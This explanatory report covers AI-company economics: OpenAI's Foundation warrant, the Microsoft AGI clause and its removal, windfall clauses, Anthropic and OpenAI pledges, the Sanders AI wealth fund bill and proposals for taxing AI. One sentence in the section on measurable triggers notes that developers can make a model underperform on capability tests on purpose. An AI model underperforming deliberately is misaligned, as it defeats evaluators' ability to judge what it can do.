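A tenfold rise in the share price from October 2025 would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares. The March valuation included the $122 billion investors had just put in, so the share price had risen by only about half since October.

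OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) points out that investors therefore can't calculate how much the warrant might dilute their stakes. The best clue is the Foundation's tax filing, which valued its ordinary shares at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, about a fifth as much. That valuation allows for the chance that the warrant will never pay out, so the warrant could be worth much more if OpenAI succeeded.

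In the $10 trillion case, the Foundation's 26% stake is worth $2.6 trillion, which is $6.4 trillion less than the $9 trillion it would have received under the cap. If the warrant added a fifth to its payout, the Foundation would get $3.1 trillion. If the warrant raised its share from 26% to 36%, the Foundation would get $3.6 trillion, still less than half of what it would have received under the cap. To close the gap, the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's share to 90%, which other investors would never have accepted. In the $3 trillion case, the share price would probably be too low for the warrant to pay anything.

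The expiry date also gives the Foundation an incentive to favor anything that raises OpenAI's share price as 2040 approaches, because it could gain a great deal. Yet its safety committee is supposed to halt dangerous releases, however much they are worth.

### Microsoft's AGI clause

The AGI clause, under which Microsoft would lose its rights once AGI arrived, dates to Microsoft's investment in July 2019. At the time, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", but not AGI itself, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune that these licences would fund the work on AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that went against its mission.

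| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly subject to a profit test from 2023 | Its access to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI declared it, and an independent panel had to verify it | Exclusive rights, a share of OpenAI's revenue, and access to research methods |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing, because Microsoft's rights no longer depend on AGI |

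The reported $100 billion profit test linked the AGI clause to the profit cap, because that sum was the most that the earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. Microsoft would therefore keep the technology until OpenAI was able to pay it in full. This makes sense as a financial bargain, but the test was whether the systems had the *ability* to generate the profits, which required a forecast that accountants could easily disagree about.

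In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those built after AGI, with safety protections. It would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

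Those research rights included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. Once the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI could apparently have kept a new model from Microsoft by not releasing it, even though Microsoft had rights to later models until 2032. The agreement would have given OpenAI another reason to keep its best AI for itself.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed, but two months later they abandoned both. Under the deal that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but other companies can now license them too. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft, up to a fixed total, until 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the share is 20% and the total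 is undisclosed.

Directions on Microsoft (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. The companies seem to have dropped it because of cloud sales rather than progress towards AGI. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business, and OpenAI wanted to sell through other clouds straight away, without having to convince a panel that it had built AGI.

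### Who gains from a declaration

Suppose OpenAI's revenue is $100 billion a year and it pays 20% of that to Microsoft. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have saved about $1.7 billion for each month earlier that AGI was verified. It could also have sold its models through Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI's other shareholders and Amazon would have gained too.

Microsoft had good reason to hope that nobody ever verified AGI. In the example, it would have lost $20 billion a year and recovered only about $5.4 billion of that through its 27% stake in OpenAI. But a declaration by OpenAI would also have lifted the limits on how much computing power Microsoft could use to build its own AGI with OpenAI's technology.

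OpenAI might also have preferred to delay declaring AGI, because it depended on Microsoft's data centres and the announcement would have attracted regulators. Only OpenAI could start the process, so the panel could reject a premature declaration but could not make an overdue one itself.

Transformer noted that the companies had not explained how the panel would work or what definition it would use. If the panel had met in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's lawyers would have pointed to AI's near-perfect scores in mathematics, and Microsoft's to the office tasks it still failed more than half the time. Honest experts could have supported either side. With billions of dollars at stake, the losing company would have had a strong incentive to challenge the experts' independence, their choice of tests and their reading of the contract.

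Brockman, OpenAI's president, made his claim about AGI that same month. The clause no longer applied, so his claim didn't affect the contract with Microsoft. If it had still applied, Microsoft would have wanted to know whether his claim counted as a declaration of AGI.

The public may not have lost much when the clause ended. Denying Microsoft access to AGI would have kept it in a company controlled by a nonprofit, as OpenAI intended in 2019, but would also have made it more likely that only one company had AGI. The public would have benefited only if OpenAI alone used AGI better than two competing companies would have.

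### Triggers that people can measure

The simplest alternative is a fixed date, such as the 2032 end of Microsoft's current licence, because the companies can't dispute whether it has arrived. But a date has no connection to what AI can do. Under the current licence, Microsoft could sell AGI for four years if OpenAI built it in 2028, but would have no right to it if OpenAI built it in 2033.

A financial trigger, such as the total OpenAI has paid Microsoft, suits a contract about dividing money because auditors can check it and the parties don't have to agree on what intelligence is. A company can delay a trigger based on profits by spending the money on new data centres or moving profits to another part of the business. Payments or revenue are harder to manipulate. A gradual change also causes fewer disputes than a sudden one. If Microsoft's percentage fell a little with each $10 billion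 it received, neither side would gain much from arguing over a single payment.

Earnings are a poor trigger for safety rules, because a dangerous model might not have earned anything yet. The October 2025 agreement used computing power to limit Microsoft's own work on AGI, with thresholds far above the size of the leading systems of the time. Computing power is fairly easy to measure before a model exists, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, after four years a developer can reach that level with a sixty-fourth of the original amount, possibly without ever crossing the threshold.

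Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring what people care about. A contract could change the parties' rights when a model does 80% of a set of paid tasks, from bookkeeping to drug design, as well as a professional and more cheaply. An outside body would need to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, because developers can train a model to pass a known test. Developers can also make a model do badly on purpose. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have wanted a high score and Microsoft a low one, so each would at least have had a reason to watch for manipulation by the other.

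Even a good trigger protects the public only as long as the parties keep it. OpenAI and Microsoft could trade away the AGI clause when it became inconvenient, and the people OpenAI's mission is supposed to benefit had no part in the negotiation. If a company wants a promise about AGI to survive its next fundraising round, it has to give someone outside the deal, such as an attorney general, the right to enforce it.

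## Promises to give away extreme profits: the windfall clause

A windfall clause is a binding promise, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Unlike the AGI clause, it would be a contract with an outside body, which would receive the money and could sue for it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a company could promise to give away its extreme profits. It would pay its owners as usual up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars of profit a year, and give everything above that to humanity. Bostrom argued that the promise would cost almost nothing to make, because any one company was very unlikely to reach the ceiling. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), who received some of their funding from OpenAI, developed this into a detailed proposal in *The Windfall Clause*.

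### How much a company would pay

The payment depends on a company's yearly pre-tax profits as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues use the rates below as an illustration. The last column shows what a company would pay if its profits equalled 2% of world output, with world output rounded to $100 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share of these profits given away | Payment on profits of $2 trillion |
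|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $100 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion on the next $900 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $200 billion on the last $1 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Nothing, since profits stop at 2% |

The company would give away $209 billion, which is 0.209% of world output and a little over 10% of its profits.

No company has ever come close to owing that much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1% bracket. The small payments in that bracket are meant to give the company and the recipients practice while little money is at stake, and to make it harder for the company to argue later that it never intended the promise to be binding.

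Even $209 billion a year would be small compared with the wages people might lose. Shared equally among everyone alive, it would be about $25 each. The clause would also pay nothing if competition kept profit margins low, even if AI had taken most people's jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause suits only a future in which one or a few companies become extraordinarily profitable, and that other futures need other policies.

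### Why directors could sign

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can give its money away if they reasonably think the gift helps the company. A windfall clause might attract idealistic researchers, please customers or make governments less inclined to seize the company's profits. A Belgian mining company that had made a fortune from uranium in the Congo had a similar motive in 1946, when it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

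Courts rarely interfere with corporate gifts. In a talk on the proposal, O'Keefe said that shareholders had challenged them in seven cases and lost every time. But Delaware requires gifts to be reasonable, and its judges have taken some guidance from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. A payment under the clause could easily exceed that limit.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running what was then a small company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

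"The Windfall Clause" estimates the cost of the promise for a hypothetical company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe about $488 billion a year, which the paper assumes would continue forever. The paper calculates that this promise would have cost $649 million in 2019, about 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. Its formula takes 10% off the value for each year of waiting. The standard method for a 10% discount rate divides by 1.1 for each year, which gives about $1.1 billion, still a small sum for a large technology company.

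The promise would cost much more now. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year from 2036, the cost today would be about $207 billion by the standard method. The directors of an ordinary company would struggle to justify that as a reasonable gift. Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic could justify it more easily because both are public benefit corporations, but their investors would have a strong reason to object. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall became more likely.

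Once a company signed, its shareholders would normally have about three years to challenge the decision, so they probably couldn't wait until the windfall arrived and then ask a court to cancel the promise.

### Collecting the money

A company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to a subsidiary, or by selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed. The contract could cover both cases by counting the profits of the whole corporate group, including the proceeds of any sale.

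Counting the whole group's profits would not stop a company from spending them on data centres. The payment could depend on the company's market value instead, since executives don't want to lower their own share price. The company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss, but it could pay in new shares.

A larger difficulty is that a company with trillions of dollars and the best AI in the world might be able to defy a court. It could find loopholes nobody had thought of, or bribe and threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing a country with strong courts, making the company pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving them access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. These measures would make an ordinary legal fight fairer, but they would not help against a company that ignored the verdict. O'Keefe said in his talk that he didn't expect the project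 to solve this problem.

The clause therefore depends on a government still strong enough to enforce it. Such a government could also tax the company even without a clause. The best argument for adding a clause is that governments spend most of their tax revenue at home, while a clause could send money to people in any country.

The recipients must also be willing to sue the company. A charity that relied on the company's goodwill might accept less than it is owed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, for one version of the proposal, giving an independent party the right to take the fund's managers to court if they neglect the fund's purpose.

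### Would a clause make the race safer?

If companies have made a binding promise to share the profits from winning the race to AGI, they have less reason to cut corners on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, adds such a promise to the racing model in which North and South trade safety for speed.

The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. How much a company dislikes the causes that receive the money is measured by *g*, which is 0 if the company values the gift as much as keeping the money and 1 if it considers the gift as bad as a disaster. When the AI works, the result is worth 1 − τ*g* to the winner and (1 − τ)(1 − *e*) + τ(1 − *g*) to the loser, where *e* is the hostility between them. The difference is (1 − τ)*e*, so winning matters less as the companies pledge more.

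The table applies these formulas with µ = 1, *e* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, assuming neither company knows its own skill or its rival's.

| Share of the prize pledged | Safety each company keeps | Expected value to each company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.38 |
| Two-thirds | 100% | 0.50 |

Although neither company much likes the causes, both do better with a large pledge, because a smaller prize from an AI that works is worth more than a larger prize that a disaster may destroy. In this example, they would gain by pledging the whole prize as long as *g* was below 0.75. Bova and colleagues find that companies generally become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous. With enough competitors, a company may sign even if it would rather see a rival win than the money go to the chosen causes.

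A company that knows it is ahead may want to sign too. In the earlier case, North led by 0.2 and could keep only 20% safety. If both companies promised to give away 89% of the prize, North could keep full safety, and its expected value would rise from 0.2 to 0.56. But a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway would gain nothing from the promise and would prefer to avoid it. This exception matters because a company with a huge lead is also the most likely to earn a windfall.

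The illustrative brackets would do little to slow a race. They take about 10% of the profits of a company earning 2% of world output, and in the table a 10% pledge raises safety by only three percentage points. To make much difference to safety, a clause would have to take most of the winner's profits. Every serious competitor would also need to sign, including those in China, since investors would otherwise prefer companies that hadn't signed. Bova and colleagues suggest that the promise should take effect only once everyone has joined.

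The model also assumes that the companies can share what they are racing for. A promise to give away profits doesn't share the power that comes from controlling AGI, so it would do little to reassure a founder who mainly wanted to keep that power from a rival.

### Who directs the giving?

In the model, all the companies have the same opinion of the causes that receive the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a 2023 post by Larks, points out that this would not be true if each company's leader chose the causes. The winner would then fund causes that it cared about but its rivals might hate.

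Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of the company that earns $2 trillion a year. The clause cuts her share of the profits from $200 billion to $179 billion, but if she directs the giving, she also controls $209 billion, most of which would otherwise have belonged to other shareholders. She can't spend that money on herself, but she may be able to spend it on political causes, which very rich people often care about more. In that case, the clause gives her more reason to win and her rivals more reason to stop her.

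Some commenters on the post replied that the 2020 proposal doesn't give the chief executive this power. The designs it outlines include a fund whose managers come from several countries, and a trust in which everyone alive has an equal share. Larks answered that no company seemed to have set up a binding trust of this kind, and that a company's managers would probably have a lot of influence over the trust's design. Larks also doubted that boards would help much, since many technology companies' boards defer to the founder.

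Another suggestion was to let shareholders direct the money in proportion to their holdings. That would remove the chief executive's extra power, but shareholders who already gave to charity could reduce their other donations.

Larks proposes that every company name the same recipients in advance, for example by promising equal cash payments to everyone. This would answer the objection because the money would go to the same people whichever company won, but it might make leaders less willing to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to win their support, but more influence would strengthen Larks's objection.

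### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation have pledged shares and a fixed sum of money, rather than a rising share of future profits.

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares would be worth roughly $65 billion at the November offering price. The Associated Press article *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes the fund as an entity within the company that might make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic mentioned AI's effects on jobs as a reason for bolder approaches.

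According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic's plan for a fund holding 5% of its shares still needed shareholders' approval when the company announced it, and the company had not said who would oversee the fund or receive the money. The board could add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base level. If the value rose 50% and the board added the 2%, the fund's stake would be worth about twice as much. This resembles the rising rates of a windfall clause, except that the board can apparently choose not to add the shares.

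Anthropic announced the fund as it prepared to go public amid growing hostility to AI (Rao 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to gain goodwill from such promises, among other benefits, so the timing doesn't make the fund insincere, but it does give Anthropic a reason to announce the gift before settling the details.

Anthropic's co-founders had already pledged 80% of their wealth, which the company's announcement describes as 80% of their "equity holdings", or shares (quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If*, 2026). The pledged shares would be about 8% of the company. Anthropic also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, and about half of its employees take part. Anthropic says all these promises together cover roughly 20% of its shares.

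In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation announced a $25 billion commitment, with no deadline, to fund work on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. At its recent pace of $1 billion of grants in eight months, the Foundation would take nearly 17 years to approve the full amount. But it could speed up, and as a charity it must also use the rest of its wealth for its mission.

| Promise | Is it binding? | Who decides the spending? | Does it grow with profits? | Do people abroad benefit? |
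|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Yes, if a company signs | An outside body, in the 2020 proposal | Yes, at rising rates | Yes, by design |
| Anthropic's fund | Not when announced, since shareholders still had to approve it | Not disclosed as of October 2026 | Yes, through the share price, and the board can add shares | Possibly, but Anthropic has not promised it |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | Apparently only morally | Each founder | Yes, through the share price | If the founders choose |
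| OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | Its charitable duties are, but the Foundation can choose the pace | The Foundation's board | No, though the value of its OpenAI stake does | Probably, through medical research |

These promises could be worth more than the illustrative windfall clause. If Anthropic's profits equaled 2% of world output, 20% of its shares would carry a claim on $400 billion of them, nearly twice the $209 billion due under the clause. The clause would provide more than the shares only if profits passed about 11% of world output. Shares also have value before any windfall, so a fund can sell some to help people who lose their jobs early on.

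The clause's advantage is that outsiders would decide how to spend the money and could sue if the company didn't pay. Anthropic could give its fund the same protection by naming independent managers, setting rules for who benefits and letting someone outside the company enforce them. It would be easier to agree on those rules now than once the fund was worth trillions of dollars.

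## Public shareholdings and taxes on AI companies

A tax, unlike a windfall clause, doesn't require a company's agreement. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the shares of the largest American AI companies, President Trump talked about taking stakes in them, and OpenAI reportedly offered a stake in itself.

### Profits, shares and votes

Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion and the government wants the public to have a fifth of it. The government could collect a fifth of the profits in tax each year, take a fifth of the shares without voting rights, or take the same shares with voting rights.

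The developer could put off paying a profit tax by spending its earnings on new data centres, as it could with a windfall clause based on profits. The data centres would still make its shares more valuable, and a government that held a fifth of the shares would have an asset worth $400 billion or more.

Taxes are easier to correct than public shareholdings, though. If a tax turns out to be too high, lawmakers can cut it the next year, but a government that has taken too many shares would have to hand back public property worth billions of dollars.

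Voting rights would let the government help choose directors or oppose a merger. Without them, it would be in the same position as Amazon and Google, which have a large claim on Anthropic's profits but no general vote.

### Half the shares: the Sanders bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. The bill would require the largest AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in their own stock. The stock would go into a public wealth fund, a publicly owned fund that holds shares or other assets for citizens.

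According to the bill's summary, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million of yearly sales from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Any company that reached this size later would owe the tax within 90 days. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that "AI services" covers developing, distributing or selling a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which the commerce secretary would adjust every year.

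Companies would also have 90 days to separate AI from their other businesses. The AI company could not lend to the other business, own shares in it or share directors with it. Google, for example, would have to split its AI from its search engine, which increasingly depends on that AI.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list Congress supplies, and the Senate would confirm them. One would represent labour, and others would have expertise in AI safety or in managing large funds. At most four could belong to the same party. Their job would be to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

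#### Checking the sums

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. But the bill also lets the government spend this money on health care, education and housing, which would reduce the payments.

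A $7 trillion fund implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth less than $3 trillion even in November, so most of the fund would have to come from chipmakers, cloud companies and others that the bill's broad definition covers.

The fund would also need cash to pay people. Unless the companies paid large dividends, the fund would have to sell about $350 billion of shares a year, more than four times what Anthropic raised from the public in its record offering. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, the public's stake would fall from 50% to 30% in ten years. Rising share prices could maintain the fund's value, but the public would still lose voting power.

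Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill bans it from using the fund to bail out AI companies. But if share prices halved, the payments would halve too.

#### Would half the shares bring half the control?

In his opinion article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation on each company's board". The bill's summary mentions voting shares but no reserved board seats, and at the two best-known developers the shares might not be enough to secure equal representation.

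At Anthropic, ordinary shares carry 49.9% of the general vote, so a fund holding half of them would have just under 25%. The founders' special share would still carry more votes. According to the summary, companies must hand over equity in exact proportion to their outstanding equity, which might entitle the fund to half of the special share's votes too. Even then, the fund would have half the general vote in elections for only three of the seven directors, because Anthropic's trust elects or nominates the other four. At OpenAI, the Foundation's special shares appoint every director. If the fund is supposed to block dangerous decisions, the bill needs to specify what happens to these special shares.

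### Smaller stakes and higher taxes

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in its April 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, two months before Sanders introduced his bill. The paper suggests that the fund could invest in both AI companies and businesses that adopt AI, and distribute the returns to citizens. Gardels quotes this passage in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* and notes that the paper leaves open how to finance the fund.

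*Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) reports that OpenAI also suggests higher taxes on corporate income and the largest capital gains, measures aimed at "sustained AI-driven returns", and perhaps taxes related to automated labour.

Altman has separately suggested a more definite plan, Gardels reports, in which companies above a certain value would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own 22% of such a company after ten years and slightly more than half after 28. The fund would therefore reach the same stake as under Sanders's bill, but investors would have decades to adjust.

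In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts OpenAI's own donation at 1% to 5% and says the company had discussed it with White House officials for over a year. The talks therefore began well before Sanders proposed taking half.

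A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth about $43 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. If a fund paid out a twentieth of that each year, every American would get about $6 a year. If all the companies covered by Sanders's bill gave 5% stakes, the payment would be about $100.

Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), which reported that Anthropic was staying out of it. He promised that "the public will become very rich", as Zuckerman (2026) recalls in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

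The Trump administration has already taken shares in other companies. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the government demanded 10% of the chipmaker Intel when it ended a Biden-era grant, and that the stake is now worth about five times what the government paid. The administration has since announced deals with more than two dozen other companies. The Intel stake shows that a government can make money from shares, but one success is weak evidence that later investments will also make money.

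Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put more emphasis on taxes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He first proposes ways to slow job losses, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he proposes supporting a large part of the workforce, for example with a universal basic income. This could be paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own.

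| Proposal | Source of the money | What people would receive | Public say over the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half the shares of large AI companies, once | A share of 5% of the fund each year, as cash or services | Votes, through seven commissioners |
| OpenAI's April paper | Undecided | Returns from a diversified fund | Undecided |
| The reported 5% stake | Donated shares | Returns on the shares | Very little at OpenAI, where the Foundation appoints the directors |
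| Amodei's economic proposals | Taxes on AI companies or capital gains | Income support, perhaps investments | None from ownership; he wants regulation to provide it |

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic suggested taxes on AI profits but did not name a rate. A company risks little by asking for a tax of unknown size, so a better test of the companies' commitment will be whether they support a specific bill. Amodei promised substantial financial backing for Anthropic's framework on job losses.

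Progress since then has been slow. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company stopped taking comments on the paper on June 9, after more than 400 responses, and was choosing who would receive research grants. A federal AI fund was still only an idea when Zuckerman wrote about it in late August. Trump ordered plans for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that an executive order cannot create one (quoted by Leddy).

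### Taxes when wages shrink

Governments now get much of their money from taxing work. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood study what would happen if AI moved most income from workers to the owners of capital, in *Public finance in the age of AI*. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, reports their formula for the most that labour taxes could raise as a share of the economy:

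(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how strongly taxable income from work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and labour gets 60% of income, roughly its share in the United States, taxes on labour income can raise at most 46% of output. The limit falls to 26% of output if labour's share is 30%, and to under 10% if its share is 10%. Real governments collect less than the limit, but they would still need other taxes long before wages disappeared.

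Korinek and Lockwood distinguish two stages. In the first, labour's share of income falls sharply, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. *Position* follows them in making consumption taxes the main replacement for taxes on labour, since people pay these whether their money comes from wages or shares. In the second stage, which arrives only in the most extreme forecasts, people would no longer be the main consumers of resources, so taxing their consumption would miss much of the economy.

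Consumption taxes have a weakness even in the first stage, because a founder who lived modestly would pay little and keep their votes and political influence.

A government could instead tax computing power or tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. Faivre and Cen report doubts about whether earlier robot tax proposals were practical or justified. Token taxes would be simpler to measure, but a hospital would pay as much tax as an advertiser for the same amount of AI. A tax on tokens that companies sell would also miss the AI that developers use internally.

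The best time for such a tax may depend on its effect on jobs. In the model of *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. The paper suggests this could happen soon.

### Can a tax on profits compensate the losers?

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which AI raises total output but makes some workers poorer. AI can replace one group, such as translators and routine coders, so their wages fall as AI gets cheaper. Engineers who build AI earn more as it improves. Jackson and Kanik ask whether the government can raise enough by taxing the winners to make up the wages the first group loses.

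When one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits are at first too small to cover the wages that workers lose. The company earns a small margin on the little AI it sells, but its price lowers the wages of every worker the AI competes with. The table applies Jackson and Kanik's formulas to their main numerical example, in which the two groups of workers are the same size. Losses and profits are percentages of economic output before AI.

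| AI's productivity, compared with when businesses first use it | Wages lost by replaceable workers | The monopolist's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8% | 3% |
| 5.9 times | 19% | 19% |
| 10 times | 24% | 32% |
| 25 times | 32% | 64% |

A tax on profits is enough by itself to compensate workers only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as at the start, and at that point the government would have to take all the profit. If the government took half the profit, as it would by owning half the shares, AI would have to be about 25 times as productive. At the current US corporate tax rate of 21%, it would have to be about 190 times as productive. These numbers come from a simple invented economy, but they suggest that neither ordinary corporate tax nor a small public stake would compensate workers early on, when many of them would most need the money.

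Taxing the engineers can preserve the other workers' old wages throughout the transition. If companies compete to sell AI, the tax rate needed rises to 25% when AI is four times as productive as at the start. It then falls to 9% when AI is 100 times as productive, because the engineers' pay grows faster than the other workers' losses. To give both groups an equal share of the gains, the rate would have to keep rising towards 50%.

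The model assumes that people work just as much when taxes rise and that AI still needs engineers, which AGI might not. Jackson and Kanik point out that the same reasoning applies to owners of other scarce things AI needs, such as chips, energy and land. A government preparing for AGI should therefore learn to tax these owners as well as the engineers.

Competition increases total output in the model, and after taxes it can leave both groups of workers better off than monopoly would. But it removes the monopoly profit. If competition between developers stays strong, the developers' shares and profits may never be worth enough to support the public, and the government will have to tax those who gain from cheap AI instead.

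### A government that regulates what it owns

A government with half of a developer's shares would lose money if it delayed one of the developer's models. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, think this would tempt the government to relax regulations, suppress competition and promote AI where it isn't appropriate. (This is Nathan Sanders, not Bernie Sanders.) Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to public ownership because they expect it to bring favourable policies worth more than the shares. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason to never let the companies fail.

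The danger is real, but taxes create it too. A government that taxes profits at 21% already gets about a fifth of any extra profit from a lax rule. Sanders and Schneier prefer taxes on data centres' energy or on tokens, but the revenue from these would also grow as people used more AI. They cite Norway, whose wealth fund owns shares in oil companies and whose government, they say, has been slow to act on the climate. But Norway paid for that fund with oil revenue, so its government would depend on oil even if the fund owned no oil shares.

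Yearly payments to voters could make the problem worse. If a safety delay cut the value of Sanders's fund by a tenth, every American would get about $100 less, and voters would complain to politicians. The bill makes the same seven people responsible for public safety and for the fund's finances without giving either priority. It would be safer to let one body vote on safety and another manage the money, and to average the payments over several years so that a single delay would hardly affect them.

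Shared ownership could also make the companies more careful, because a fund that owned half of each would profit about as much whichever one won the race. The commissioners could vote for the same period of testing at every company. However, they could also increase the fund's profits by voting to keep prices high at all of them.

### Would the companies leave?

OpenAI could not avoid Sanders's tax just by registering in another country. The bill would still tax a company that moved abroad if Americans continued to manage and control it from the United States, or if most of its shareholders stayed the same.

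These rules would do less to keep a future company like OpenAI in the country. Its founders would know that they and their investors would lose half their shares when sales reached $200 million. Some founders would start their companies abroad, and others would try to keep sales just below $200 million. A tax that rose gradually with a company's size would remove that sudden jump. Altman's yearly 2.5% tax would be less abrupt, though investors would still expect the government's stake to grow every year.

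Opponents would also challenge the bill in court as a seizure of private property. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, is unsure whether such a transfer is legally or politically feasible. It also cites polls suggesting that most American workers support some kind of public AI fund or dividend.

### Putting the fund in one industry

Norway uses its fund to become less dependent on oil. The fund owns shares in thousands of companies around the world, according to Zuckerman. Sanders's fund would instead make the public more dependent on AI, because all of its initial shares would be in AI companies and their suppliers. Fortune (2026) asks what would happen if those companies turned out to be uncompetitive or unprofitable.

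Some of this risk is useful to people worried about losing their jobs to AI. If AI falls short of expectations, the fund will shrink, but fewer people will have lost their jobs. If developers become very profitable by replacing workers, the fund will grow when more people need it.

Sanders's fund would not adequately compensate people who lost their jobs to AI if competition passed most of the gains to businesses that use AI. OpenAI's version would compensate them better because it would also invest in those businesses. Sanders could get a similar result by letting the commissioners gradually exchange AI shares for a broad mix of other shares, although they would lose votes at the AI companies as they did so.

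### People outside the United States

Sanders argues that because AI comes from "the collective knowledge of humanity", its wealth must benefit humanity. His bill would pay only Americans, but under his argument a Kenyan novelist whose books helped train a model has the same claim as an American one. If the fund shared its $350 billion with everyone alive, each person would get about $43 a year, but few American politicians would vote for that.

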